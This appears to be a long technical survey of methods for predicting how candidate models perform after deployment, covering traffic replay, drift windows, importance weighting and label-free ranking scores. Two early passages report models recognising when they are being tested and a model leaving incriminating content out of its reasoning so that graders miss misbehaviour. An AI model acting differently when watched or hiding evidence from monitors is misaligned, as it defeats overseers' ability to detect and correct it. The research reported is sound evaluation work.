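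Simulation errors cancel only approximately when candidates behave differently. A badly simulated search tool, for instance, would distort the results most for a candidate that searches often. OpenAI also could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation in ways that made the new measurements not comparable with the old ones. A developer who wants to learn from past forecasts has to keep the old graders and settings running.

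### Whether models can tell that they are being tested

Some models behave differently when they recognise a test. If one candidate does this more than another, ordinary tests may rank them wrongly. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts to separate copies of the model and asked whether each came from real use or a test. The copies labelled 98.9–100% of the runs from traditional coding, mathematics and misbehaviour tests as tests. They also labelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests, many from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. OpenAI reports a rate of 5.1% for simulated conversations.

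The copies relied mostly on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. The model's written reasoning showed a similar difference, with mentions of being tested for alignment in 1.2–26.8% of runs on tests designed to reveal misbehaviour, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

The simulated conversations in this experiment were GPT-5.2's own, so the experiment doesn't show whether a candidate would detect that a different model had written the earlier replies. Before a release, a different model normally has written them.

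### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers, and developers without their own chatbot, can't use ChatGPT's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from people who shared their chats in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through each of three GPT-5 models. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent OpenAI traffic. They were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

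Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, examined where WildChat's predictions are inaccurate. Its conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024. About two thirds of those sampled had only one or two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting. Within each category, the paper ranked five OpenAI models by WildChat and by real use, and the two rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.57. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to using tools or carrying out long tasks than for the rest. WildChat is therefore a reasonable fallback for comparing ordinary chatbots but a poor one for comparing agents.

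Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model judging the replies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented scenarios, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical (rank correlation 0.97). They caution that both methods may be measuring general quality, and that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. They had no real traffic from the other companies to check the ranking against.

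### How far back to go

Old traffic may no longer resemble what people send, but using only the newest leaves a small sample. Han and colleagues, whose apartment-price experiment showed how much this choice can matter, express the trade-off as a bound. If a developer estimates some current quantity by averaging over the last k periods, then with high probability

error ≤ φ(k) + ψ(k)

where φ(k) is the largest difference between any of those periods and the current one, and ψ(k) is the sampling error. A longer window can only increase φ, while ψ usually shrinks roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of examples. Suppose there is one example per period and the quantity drifts by at most Δ each time. The best window is then proportional to Δ^(−2/3) and the error to Δ^(1/3), so if the drift becomes eight times slower, the developer should look back four times as far and can expect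 half the error.

The drift is unknown in practice, so the adaptive rolling window method of Han and colleagues estimates it by comparing each window with every shorter one. For each pair, it takes the difference between the two averages, subtracts both sampling errors and treats any remainder as drift. It then picks the window with the smallest sum of detected drift and sampling error.

Suppose long documents made up 8%, 10%, 12%, 20%, 21% and 22% of traffic over the past six months, because a law firm became a customer three months ago. The developer checks the length of 1,000 documents from each month. If the samples happen to match the true shares, and the sampling error is the usual 95% margin, the calculation goes as follows:

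| Months used | Average share | Sampling error (points) | Detected drift (points) | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 22.0% | 2.6 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.5% | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 21.0% | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 18.8% | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 17.0% | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 15.5% | 0.9 | 3.3 | 4.2 |

The method picks a four-month window, which is slightly too long because it includes a month from before the law firm arrived. Its average is still above the 17.8% at which B becomes better than A, so the developer correctly chooses B, whereas the six-month average would have favoured A. With only 100 documents a month, the sampling errors would be about three times larger and would hide the drift. The method would then use all six months and choose A, which would do about 0.4 percentage points worse than B if the share stays at 22%.

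When the correct answers for the logged inputs are known, the method can work directly on the difference between two models' losses. A change that makes the task harder for both models by the same amount then doesn't shorten the window. For more than two candidates, Han and colleagues run a knockout tournament, comparing A with B, then the winner with C, and choosing a new window each time. With m candidates, this takes m − 1 comparisons.

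On the apartment prices, the adaptive method's error was 0.071, slightly above that of the best fixed window. A second experiment involved estimating the share of each week's new machine-learning papers that were about deep learning. That share drifted slowly, so long windows did best. The error was 0.0017 with a 64-week window, 0.0024 with the adaptive method and 0.0067 with a one-week window. In both experiments, the best fixed window beat the adaptive method, but a developer would have had to know in advance which window that was.

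Fairly short windows seem to suit ChatGPT's traffic better. Williams and colleagues found that a misbehaviour's rate typically varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next. They had sampled from long periods and concluded that recent traffic might have been better. Some of the weekly variation may have come from updates to the model's instructions, not from users. Recent traffic can mislead when demand is seasonal. For a tax adviser's chatbot that launches in April, traffic from last April may be more informative than traffic from February and March. The adaptive window can't include last April without the months since, because it always extends back from the latest period.

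### What past traffic can't cover

Old logs contain few requests for things the old product couldn't do. If the new document classifier is the first to accept spreadsheets, replay gives no information about how well the candidates handle them. Williams and colleagues warn against relying on their results when a new model greatly changes what users can do with it. Users and attackers may also change their behaviour in response to the model.

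Replay can also miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Comparing candidates takes more data than detecting a failure. If two models misbehave in 10 and 15 of every 100,000 replies, replaying 100,000 prefixes through each will produce about 10 and 15 cases, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the prefixes most likely to cause trouble and then correcting for the oversampling, but they have not tested this. For severe and rare harms, the developer still needs tests that deliberately provoke them.

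Replay is also difficult when a model acts on the world. A coding agent may edit files and send network requests hundreds of times in one task, and each result depends on the state of the system at that moment. Giving an unreleased candidate access to the live system could cause the damage that the developer is trying to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a language model simulate the result of each action, using about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given its coding agent, Codex. When the simulator had little information, a second model that had to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator also had the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past results and read-only access to network services. OpenAI reports 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

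OpenAI has used this method on later models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. However, the graders rely on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in that reasoning. Some of the drop in flags could therefore be due to misbehaviour that the graders missed.

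A developer releasing a first product has no traffic to replay and may have to invent some. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, tests customer-service agents on synthetic customers. Language models play customers with assigned personalities and goals, and the simulator makes up the results of the agent's tool calls. The simulator needs only a description of the agent and its tools, but Nubank also had thousands of real conversations for setting it up, so the results are better evidence for developers with some past traffic than for those with none.

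Nubank compared simulated and real failure scores for four versions of an agent that it had already deployed. The simulator correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the middle two. The correlation was 0.74, which could easily arise by chance with only four versions. A simpler simulator, which just prompted language models to play the customer and the tools, ranked the best version last. The synthetic customers were also wordier. Only 22% of them wrote 50 words or fewer in a whole conversation, compared with 89% of real customers.

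The simulation still helped narrow the field. Alcobaça and colleagues tried 29 configurations of a newer agent in more than 16,000 simulated conversations and picked one based on Qwen3.5, a model with downloadable weights. In simulation, this model failed at looking up information 35.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% for the model then in use, so they adjusted its instructions to reduce these failures. They then gave it to some real customers while others kept the old model. The share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a human rose by 8.8 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction. Because the live test compared the new model only with the old one, it could not show whether the chosen configuration was the best of the 29.

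## Reweighting test results to match deployment

Replaying traffic gives the right mix of inputs, but someone still has to grade the new outputs. A developer with labelled validation data can often avoid this grading by giving some validation results more weight. If an input is four times as common in deployment as in the validation set, its result counts four times, and the weighted average estimates the deployment risk.

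To see why this works, let p(x) be the frequency of input x in the source distribution, q(x) its frequency in deployment, and r(x) the model's average loss on it. Then

deployment risk = Σₓ q(x) r(x) = Σₓ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · r(x) = E[w(x) ℓ(h(x), y)]

where w(x) = q(x)/p(x) is the importance weight and the last average is over the source distribution. The middle step only multiplies and divides by p(x). The same r(x) appears throughout, so the identity requires covariate shift. It also requires p(x) to be above zero wherever q(x) is. In other words, the validation data must cover every region of deployment, because no weight can make up for a kind of input that the developer never tested.

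Suppose that the document classifiers will face 40% short English texts, 40% long documents and 20% non-English texts. The weights and the weighted errors are then:

| Domain | Validation share | Deployment share | Weight | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short English texts | 80% | 40% | 0.5 | 16 | 24 | 48 |
| Long documents | 10% | 40% | 4 | 80 | 52 | 48 |
| Non-English texts | 10% | 20% | 2 | 20 | 16 | 22 |
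| Total | | | | 116 | 92 | 118 |

Dividing by the 1,000 validation cases gives risks of 11.6% for A, 9.2% for B and 11.8% for C, the same as averaging by domain did earlier, so B has the lowest risk. Importance weights are more general than domain averages, though, because every input can have its own weight even if it doesn't belong to a named domain.

The weights also provide a partial check on whether the validation data cover all of deployment. Here they average exactly 1, as correct weights should when coverage is complete. If 10% of deployment inputs were spreadsheets and the validation data had none, the weights would average about 0.9, because they would account for only 90% of deployment. Rescaling the weights to average 1, a common step, would hide this shortfall.

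### Importance-weighted cross-validation

Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, apply the identity to cross-validation. For data split into k parts, they multiply each test loss by its weight:

estimated risk = (1/k) Σⱼ (1/nⱼ) Σ w(x) ℓ(h₋ⱼ(x), y)

The inner sum runs over the nⱼ examples in part j, and h₋ⱼ is the model trained without them. When each part is a single example, the estimate is unbiased for the deployment risk of a model trained on n − 1 examples. The proof applies the identity to one left-out example at a time, so the result holds for any loss, model or training method. A developer choosing among models that are already trained can skip retraining and use one weighted validation set. The formula also works under label shift if the weights are ratios of class frequencies, such as those from black-box shift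 estimation.

In one simulation, Sugiyama and colleagues fitted straight lines to a curve, with training inputs centred on 1 and test inputs centred on 2. The 11 candidates differed in how strongly their training compensated for the shift. Over 1,000 runs, the candidates chosen by weighted cross-validation had an average squared error of 0.077, compared with 0.356 for those chosen by ordinary cross-validation. Choosing the best candidate in every run would have given 0.069. In a simulated classification task, the error rates were 10.8% with weighted cross-validation, 13.2% with ordinary cross-validation and 9.0% with the best choice in each run.

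The gains were much smaller on real data. Sugiyama and colleagues used 14 sets of brain recordings from five people, in which a classifier had to identify which movement a person was preparing. Brain signals drift between sessions, so they estimated the weights from unlabelled recordings made early in the test session. Weighted cross-validation did better than ordinary cross-validation on three sets, by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points, and equally well on the other 11. They also caution that an unbiased estimate can still lead to bad choices if its variance is high.

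### Getting the weights from a classifier

The two frequencies p(x) and q(x) are hard to estimate for text or images, because almost every input is unique. But the weights require only their ratio, and a developer can get that by training a classifier to tell source inputs from deployment inputs. You, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, use the formula

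w(x) = (source inputs / deployment inputs) × P(deployment | x) / P(source | x)

where the first fraction compares the numbers of inputs used to train the classifier. Suppose the developer pools the 1,000 validation cases with 5,000 unlabelled deployment inputs in the 40 / 40 / 20 mix. The pool has 100 long documents from validation and 2,000 from deployment, so a good classifier gives a long document odds of 20 to 1 of coming from deployment. Multiplying by 1,000/5,000 gives the correct weight of 4.

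The classifier's probabilities must be accurate, especially near 0 and 1. If it gives an input a 99% probability of coming from deployment instead of the correct 98%, the odds rise from 49 to 99, and the weight roughly doubles. The classifier may also use differences unrelated to the candidates' errors. If all the validation documents are from last year and all the deployment documents are from this year, a classifier with access to the dates can separate them perfectly. The validation documents then get weights near zero, even though the date may not affect how hard a document is to classify.

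### How much information is left

Weighting makes some results count more, but it doesn't add data. The usual formula for the effective sample size is

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If the losses have the same variance σ² everywhere, the weighted average has variance σ² Σ wᵢ² / (Σ wᵢ)². An unweighted average of (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² losses would have the same variance, so this number is called the effective sample size. In the example, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to 800 × 0.25 + 100 × 16 + 100 × 4 = 2,200. The effective sample size is 1,000² / 2,200, or about 455.

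Even this is too optimistic for model A, because A makes most of its errors on long documents, where the weights are largest. If the number of cases in each domain is fixed, weighting raises the standard error of A's estimated risk from 0.75 to 1.7 percentage points. About 340 labelled deployment inputs would give the same standard error. The 100 long documents account for 85% of the variance. One error on a long document adds 0.4 points to a model's estimated risk, as much as eight errors on short texts.

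The problem is worse for rarer inputs. If long documents made up 0.1% of the source distribution, more than a third of 1,000-case validation samples would contain none, and the estimate would leave out 40% of deployment. Other samples would contain two or three, giving error estimates that are far too high for a model that fails on them. The estimate is right on average but often too low. In their survey, Kimura and Hino cite experiments by Kouw and Loog (2016) in which importance-weighted estimates consistently fell below the true error.

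Better weights can't fix a shortage of relevant data. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* tests a method that uses importance weights to set prediction intervals and gives no interval when it has too little relevant data. Across seven engineering datasets, the method gave no interval for 85% of inputs under severe shift. Using exact weights instead of estimated ones didn't lower that share, because the effective samples were still too small. On a concrete-strength dataset, the few intervals it did give contained the true value only 67% of the time, although the target was 95%.

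### Comparing two models on the same cases

To choose between A and B, the developer should estimate the difference between their risks directly, by weighting the difference between their losses on each case:

estimated gap = (1/n) Σ wᵢ (loss of A on case i − loss of B on case i)

Cases that both models get right or both get wrong add nothing to the estimated gap between them. Suppose exactly one of the two models is wrong on each of 24 short texts, 11 long documents and 4 non-English texts. The estimated gap is 2.4 points in B's favour, with a standard error of 1.4. Testing A and B on separate samples of the same size would give a standard error of 2.3.

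The 95% interval for the gap is −0.3 to 5.1 points, so B is probably better, but the evidence isn't conclusive. Six more errors by B on long documents would erase its lead. Labelling another 100 long documents would cut the standard error to about 1.0, while labelling another 800 short texts would barely change it. The developer can therefore also use the weights to work out which new labels would be most useful.

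An error in a case's weight also cancels if both models get that case wrong, but only if they use the same weights.

### Making the weights less extreme

The simplest way to reduce the variance is clipping, which replaces every weight above some limit with the limit itself. Kimura and Hino describe two smoother alternatives for training models, and both can also be used in validation. Flattened weights are w^λ, with λ between 0 and 1. Relative weights are q(x) / [(1 − λ)p(x) + λq(x)] and can never exceed 1/λ. All three methods make the estimate steadier but biased, as the example shows when the weights are rescaled to average 1:

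| Method | Weights (short / long / non-English) | Effective sample size | Risk of A | Risk of B | B's lead (points) | Standard error of lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full weights | 0.5 / 4 / 2 | 455 | 11.6% | 9.2% | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Clipped at 3 | 0.5 / 3 / 2 | 540 | 10.7% | 8.8% | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Flattened, λ = 0.5 | 0.71 / 2 / 1.41 | 823 | 8.5% | 7.9% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Relative, λ = 0.5 | 0.67 / 1.6 / 1.33 | 866 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
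| No weights | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1,000 | 6.2% | 6.9% | −0.7 | 0.6 |

Each method moves the estimate back towards the validation mix. The standard error falls, but B's lead falls faster, so the evidence for B, the right model, gets weaker. Clipping with a limit below about 0.9 would favour A.

Clipping is more useful when the weights come from a classifier that gives a few unusual inputs very large weights. A single validation case with a weight of 200 can change a model's estimated risk by 20 points, and that weight is probably wrong. But Chen, Goel and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mandoline* that clipping does not remove the causes of the variance, which they identify as inputs with too many dimensions and source and deployment distributions that barely overlap.

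### Control variates and Deep Embedded Validation

A control variate is a quantity with a known average that tends to rise and fall with the one being estimated. Importance weights can serve as their own control variate because they should average 1. If the weights in a particular sample average 1.07, the sample probably contains too many heavily weighted cases, and the estimated risk is probably off as well. The corrected estimate is

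estimated risk = mean(wℓ) + η [mean(w) − 1], with η = −Cov(wℓ, w) / Var(w)

Suppose a different validation sample from the same source happened to contain 780 short texts, 120 long documents and 100 non-English texts. With the same weights and error rates as before, A's weighted risk would be 13.2%, above the true 11.6%. The weights average 1.07 and η is about −0.21, so the correction subtracts 1.5 points and leaves 11.7%. Dividing the weighted risk by the average weight would give 12.3%. If ρ is the correlation between wℓ and w, the best choice of η multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ². In practice η has to be estimated, and a few huge weights can make the estimate unreliable. The correction is also misleading if the weights average less than 1 because the validation data don't cover all of deployment.

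You and colleagues combine this correction with weights calculated from each model's internal features, in a method called Deep Embedded Validation (DEV). They designed it for domain adaptation, in which developers train a network on labelled source data and unlabelled target data, often so that its features look similar for both. The features can overlap even when the raw images hardly do. For each candidate, DEV works as follows:

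1. Run the training, validation and deployment inputs through the model and record its features.
2. Train a small classifier to tell the training features from the deployment features.
3. Use the classifier's odds to calculate a weight for each validation case.
4. Calculate the weighted risk and apply the control variate.

The developer then picks the candidate with the lowest corrected risk. For losses between 0 and 1, the variance of a single weighted loss is at most the average squared weight minus the squared risk. The average squared weight is 2.2 in the document example and approaches 1 as the two sets of features become more alike.

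The main test used VisDA, whose labelled images are computer renderings and whose target images are photographs. The candidates were versions of one domain-adaptation model with different training settings. The version that DEV selected was 72.4% accurate on the photographs, within 0.13 points of the best available. Without the control variate, the selected version was 70.2% accurate. Choosing by the unweighted error on rendered images gave 66.4%. Importance weighting with features from a standard pretrained network gave 54.7%, much worse than using no weights. On Office-31, a smaller collection of product and office photographs, the average accuracies were 87.8% for DEV, 83.7% for weighting with pretrained features and 82.6% for the unweighted error.

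DEV requires covariate shift to hold for the features as well as for the inputs, and this condition can fail if a model's features omit important information. Suppose A's features contain no information about document length. The weighting classifier then can't distinguish long documents from short ones, so it gives both a weight of 0.89, and it gives non-English texts a weight of 2. A's estimated risk is 6.6% instead of 11.6%, which ranks A above B. DEV also gives each candidate its own weights, so errors in the weights no longer cancel when the developer compares two models. Separate benchmarks of selection methods are better evidence of DEV's general performance than these first experiments.

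### Weighting by slices

A developer who knows roughly what will change can calculate the weights from that alone. In Mandoline, a method by Chen and colleagues, the developer writes yes-or-no rules called slicing functions, such as "the text contains the word *not*" or "the image is blurry". Each input becomes a list of yes and no answers. Mandoline then compares how common these answers are in the validation and deployment data, and weights the validation data to match. The rules may be inaccurate or overlap, and the developer can specify how often each one is likely to be wrong.

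The document example uses weights of this kind, with one slice per domain. Weighting by slice ignores irrelevant differences such as dates, but it biases the estimate if something relevant changes within a slice. Suppose 20% of the long documents in validation are contracts, and A gets 40% of those wrong but 15% of the others. If contracts rise to half of the long documents in deployment, A's true risk is 14.6%, while the estimate stays at 11.6%. Adding a slice for contracts removes the bias, but the estimate then relies heavily on 20 long contracts with a weight of 10 each, and the effective sample size falls from 455 to about 323.

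Chen and colleagues tested Mandoline on several kinds of shift. In celebrity photographs, they raised the share of blurry images from 1% to 30%. With one slice for blurriness, Mandoline's accuracy estimates for classifiers that distinguish men from women were off by 0.16 percentage points on average. Estimates using plain classifier weights were off by about 0.5 points, and unweighted estimates by more than 1.7. But on online comments with a changed mix of identity groups, plain classifier weights were more accurate, with an error of 0.03 points compared with 0.12 for Mandoline. Crude keyword rules, such as looking for "man" or "men", worked about as well there as human annotations.

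A harder test used eight published models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The labelled validation data came from a single genre of text and the target data from many. The slices recorded each model's prediction and how uncertain it was. Mandoline's accuracy estimates were off by 3.6 points on average and 5.9 at worst, compared with 6.2 and 15.6 without weighting and 5.5 and 17.9 with plain classifier weights. Its ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.786 with the true ranking, which means that 3 of the 28 pairs of models were in the wrong order. All three pairs were among the top three models, so Mandoline must have reversed their order and put the third-best model first. These models differed by only about one point of accuracy, so the selection regret would have been small.

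The choice of slices can matter more than the weighting algorithm. Chen and colleagues also estimated accuracy on a dataset of sentence pairs designed to trick models that rely on shared words, using validation data that contained only a few such pairs. With one slice for shared words, their estimates were off by 16.9 points on average. Adding three more sets of slices reduced the error to 5.9 points, and adding the output of a source-versus-deployment classifier as another slice reduced it to 0.6. A developer without deployment labels could not have measured this improvement or known when to stop adding slices.

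### When only some outcomes were recorded

Often a case has a validation label only because someone decided to check it. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan, and a hospital learns a test result only if a doctor orders the test. Suppose the developer has records of 1,000 long documents, half of them contracts, and reviewers checked 450 of the contracts but only 50 of the others. If model A gets 30% of contracts and 10% of the others wrong, it makes 140 errors on the 500 checked documents, or 28%, but its true error rate on all 1,000 is 20%. Dividing each error found by the probability that reviewers would check that kind of document gives the correct rate, 135/0.9 + 5/0.1 = 200 errors in 1,000.

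Ulichney and Coston combine this correction with importance weighting. They also train a model μ(x) to predict the candidate's loss on any input. Their estimator can be written as

estimated risk = average of μ(x) over deployment inputs + (1/nₛ) Σ [w(x)/π(x)] (actual loss − μ(x))

where nₛ is the number of source cases, the sum covers those with labels, and π(x) is the probability that a source case like x has one. The first term predicts the deployment risk directly, and the second corrects the predictions using cases where the true loss is known. Statisticians call this kind of estimator doubly robust. The remaining bias depends on the error in μ multiplied by the errors in the weights and labelling probabilities, so it is small if either part is nearly right. To compare two candidates, the developer can use the difference between their losses in place of the loss.

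The method assumes covariate shift, bounded weights, and some chance of a label for every kind of source case. It also assumes that whether a case was labeled depended only on information in x. The correction fails if, for example, a doctor ordered a test because a patient looked ill and the records don't mention the patient's appearance.

In the main experiment, Ulichney and Coston trained a model on intensive-care patients from one hospital and estimated its risk at three others whose patients differed in age and ethnicity. The patient records were real, but the researchers simulated the outcomes and which ones were recorded, so that they would know the true risk. The doubly robust estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals. Its advantage in total error was less clear, because correcting only for covariate shift did about as well at one hospital, correcting only for missing labels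 did about as well at another, and the results at the third were too uncertain to separate the methods. Every method became biased when the researchers made hidden information affect both labelling and outcomes, or changed the relation between inputs and outcomes. They did not test whether the estimator ranks several models correctly.

### The cost of correcting a real gate

Developers can also use reweighting to decide how cautiously a chosen model should act. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that sort users' requests by intent, such as checking a bank balance. A gate lets the model answer only when it seems likely to be right, and the developer sets the gate's threshold on labelled data so that at least 90% of the model's answers are correct. When the researchers raised the share of requests that fit none of the known intents to 30% and kept the old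 threshold, the share of correct answers fell to 75.3%.

Reweighting the labelled data with the exact class frequencies raised precision to 93.5%, which met the target, but the gate then answered only 45.5% of requests, and the rest had to be handled another way. When the researchers instead estimated the frequencies with a classifier, the gate answered 68.7% of requests, but its precision was 86.7%, below the target.

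Priye and colleagues also tested conditional shift by turning some of the models' confident, correct answers into errors without changing the inputs. Weights based on the inputs cannot correct for this because p(x) and q(x) are identical, so every weight is 1. Reweighting would also fail if a company rewrote its filing rules and B's error rate on long documents rose from 13% to 25%. B's true risk in the 40 / 40 / 20 mix would be 14.0%, but its reweighted risk would still be 9.2%, so the developer would still choose B even if A's risk were still 11.6%.

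When the change affected 5% of cases, resetting the threshold with new deployment labels brought precision back to 91.3%, with the gate answering 51.7% of requests. When it affected 10%, no threshold passed the test and the gate answered nothing. Smaller changes were hard to detect. A monitor that checked the labels of 5% of traffic detected a change affecting 2.5% of cases only 11.3% of the time within 2,000 checks.

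## Ranking models with few or no deployment labels

Reweighting relies on old labels, so it fails when the correct answers change. A developer with unlabelled deployment inputs can instead run the candidates on them and look for signs of error in the outputs, such as low confidence or frequent disagreement. Researchers have proposed many scores based on such signs. Each score relies on an assumption about how a model's outputs relate to the correct answers, and no score can be reliable without one.

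### Why unlabelled inputs are not enough

Suppose the developer runs models A and B on 5,000 deployment documents in the 40 / 40 / 20 mix, and the models give different answers on 320 of them. If the company has kept its filing rules, B is right on 220 of those and A on the other 100, so B's error rate is 2.4 percentage points lower. If the company has rewritten its rules, A may be right on 220 and B on 100. The documents, the models' outputs and the old validation labels are the same in both cases, so a method that uses only these will choose the same model in both and be wrong in one.

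Choosing at random doesn't solve this problem. If a method picks B with probability p, its expected selection regret is 2.4(1 − p) points under the old rules and 2.4p points under the new ones. The two add up to 2.4, so at least one is 1.2 or more. Tossing a coin gives 1.2 in both cases, and no label-free method can guarantee lower regret.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this type for prediction sets, which are lists of plausible answers that a classifier returns when it is unsure. A class goes on the list if it fits the input well enough, and each class's threshold must be loose enough to list the class for most inputs that truly belong to it. The proof uses two deployment distributions with identical inputs and source data. A certain class occurs only among inputs where it is easy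 to recognise in the first distribution, but in the second it also occurs among inputs it seems to fit badly, so it needs a looser threshold. Without deployment labels, a rule returns the same lists in both cases, even if it has unlimited unlabelled inputs. If those lists include the class often enough for the second distribution, they are needlessly long for the first. The theorem doesn't cover ranking models, but the reasoning is the same as in the filing example.

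An assumption helps by ruling out one of the two cases. Under covariate shift, for instance, the correct answer for a given document can't change, so the company can't have rewritten its rules. Han, Qu and colleagues note that their result doesn't rule out label-free guarantees under covariate shift, under label shift or when the difference between the two distributions is bounded. Most of the scores below depend on looser assumptions about how models behave.

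### Confidence and diversity

The simplest score is average confidence, the highest probability that a model gives to any class, averaged over the deployment inputs. A close relative is the average entropy,

entropy of one prediction = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

where pⱼ is the probability given to class j. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and highest when it considers every class equally likely. Both scores assume that a more confident model is more often right.

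Models differ in how overconfident they are, and average thresholded confidence adjusts for this using each model's accuracy on the validation data. Model A is right on 93.8% of validation cases, so the developer finds the confidence level that 93.8% of all validation cases exceed. If only 90% of deployment inputs exceed it, the estimate of A's deployment accuracy is 90%. The method assumes that a given level of confidence corresponds to the same accuracy in deployment as in validation.

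All these scores fail when a model is confidently wrong. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2022) gives the example of a model that puts every input in the same class. If the model is nearly certain each time, its entropy is almost zero, which is close to the best possible score.

One remedy is to check that the predictions are also spread across the classes. The nuclear norm measures confidence and spread together. Put the model's probabilities in a table P with one row for each of n inputs and one column for each of k classes. Then

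score = (sum of the singular values of P) / √(min(n, k) × n)

The singular values measure how much of the table lies along each of several independent directions. If every row is the same, only one of them is above zero. With four inputs and two classes, the scores are:

| Predictions | Average confidence | Nuclear norm score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certain, two inputs in each class | 1.00 | 1.00 |
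| Certain, all four inputs in one class | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 50% for each class on every input | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The nuclear norm works best when the classes are about equally common. With two classes, one of which contains 90% of the inputs, a perfect and fully certain classifier scores 0.89. A classifier that is just as certain but splits its predictions 70/30 scores 0.98, even though it must be wrong on at least 20% of the inputs.

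Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, compared 12 scores by how well they ranked image classifiers on 13 shifted test sets. The average rank correlations with true performance for four of the scores were:

| Score | ImageNet variants | CIFAR-10 variants | Tissue, wildlife and drawings | Average of the three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average confidence | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
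| Thresholded confidence | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Spread of predictions only | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The nuclear norm had the best average of all 12 scores. Thresholded confidence did as well on the ImageNet variants, but its correlation on the tissue images was only 0.11, compared with 0.77 for the nuclear norm. In a separate test that made some classes rarer, the nuclear norm became less reliable once the rarest class was less than 40% as common as the most common one, while average confidence stayed reliable at every level of imbalance. These pools contained dozens of very different models (well over a hundred for ImageNet), so a high correlation doesn't show that a score can tell the best few apart.

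### Clusters and consensus

Another approach is to cluster the deployment inputs by each candidate's internal features and measure how closely the clusters match that candidate's predicted classes. The usual measure, adjusted mutual information, is about 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. This approach assumes that inputs of the same class form a cluster. If a document classifier's features separate English from French more sharply than contracts from invoices, the clusters will correspond to languages, and the score will be a poor measure of accuracy.

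Soft neighbourhood density, a related score, is high when each input has many close neighbours. Musgrave and colleagues point out that a model that maps all its inputs into one cluster gets a high score but has low accuracy.

A developer can also compare the candidates' predictions with one another. Copies of a network trained from different random seeds often disagree about as frequently as they make mistakes, so frequent disagreement suggests a high error rate. The original proof of this link assumes that the copies' combined confidence is accurate for each class, but this condition doesn't seem to be necessary. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for predicting performance under shift, found that the condition failed on two shifted image sets where agreement still predicted performance well. The rank correlation was 0.979 on microscope images of cells and 0.926 on artistic renditions, even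 though the confidence errors were much larger on the cells.

Agreement between models is a poor guide to their accuracy when they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined pairs of language models on questions that both got wrong. On one benchmark, two models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time, but 97.5% of pairs matched more often than that. Two related Llama models chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time.

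Suppose the developer adds a fourth candidate, a lightly retrained copy of A that always agrees with A. On the 320 documents where A and B disagree, A and its copy outvote B every time. Measured against the majority vote of these three models, A has no errors and B has an error rate of 6.4%, although B is the better model under the old filing rules. A developer should remove near-copies from the pool before using any consensus score.

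*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) examines a related problem, choosing among weak supervisors, which are imperfect models whose labels are used to train a "student" model. With at least three supervisors, unlabelled data can supply everything needed for the choice except one number, provided each supervisor's errors are unrelated to the outputs of the other supervisors' students. It is not enough for the supervisors' errors to be unrelated to one another.

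### Agreement-on-the-line

The correlation that Miller and colleagues found between ordinary and shifted accuracy is often close to linear across many models. Checking directly whether it holds in a particular deployment requires deployment labels, but *Agreement-on-the-Line* gives a way to check without them. For neural networks, the rates at which pairs of models agree tend to lie on a line exactly when the accuracies do, and the two lines have almost the same slope and intercept.

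The simpler of its two algorithms works as follows:

1. On the validation data, measure each model's accuracy and how often each pair of models agrees.
2. On the unlabelled deployment inputs, measure how often each pair agrees.
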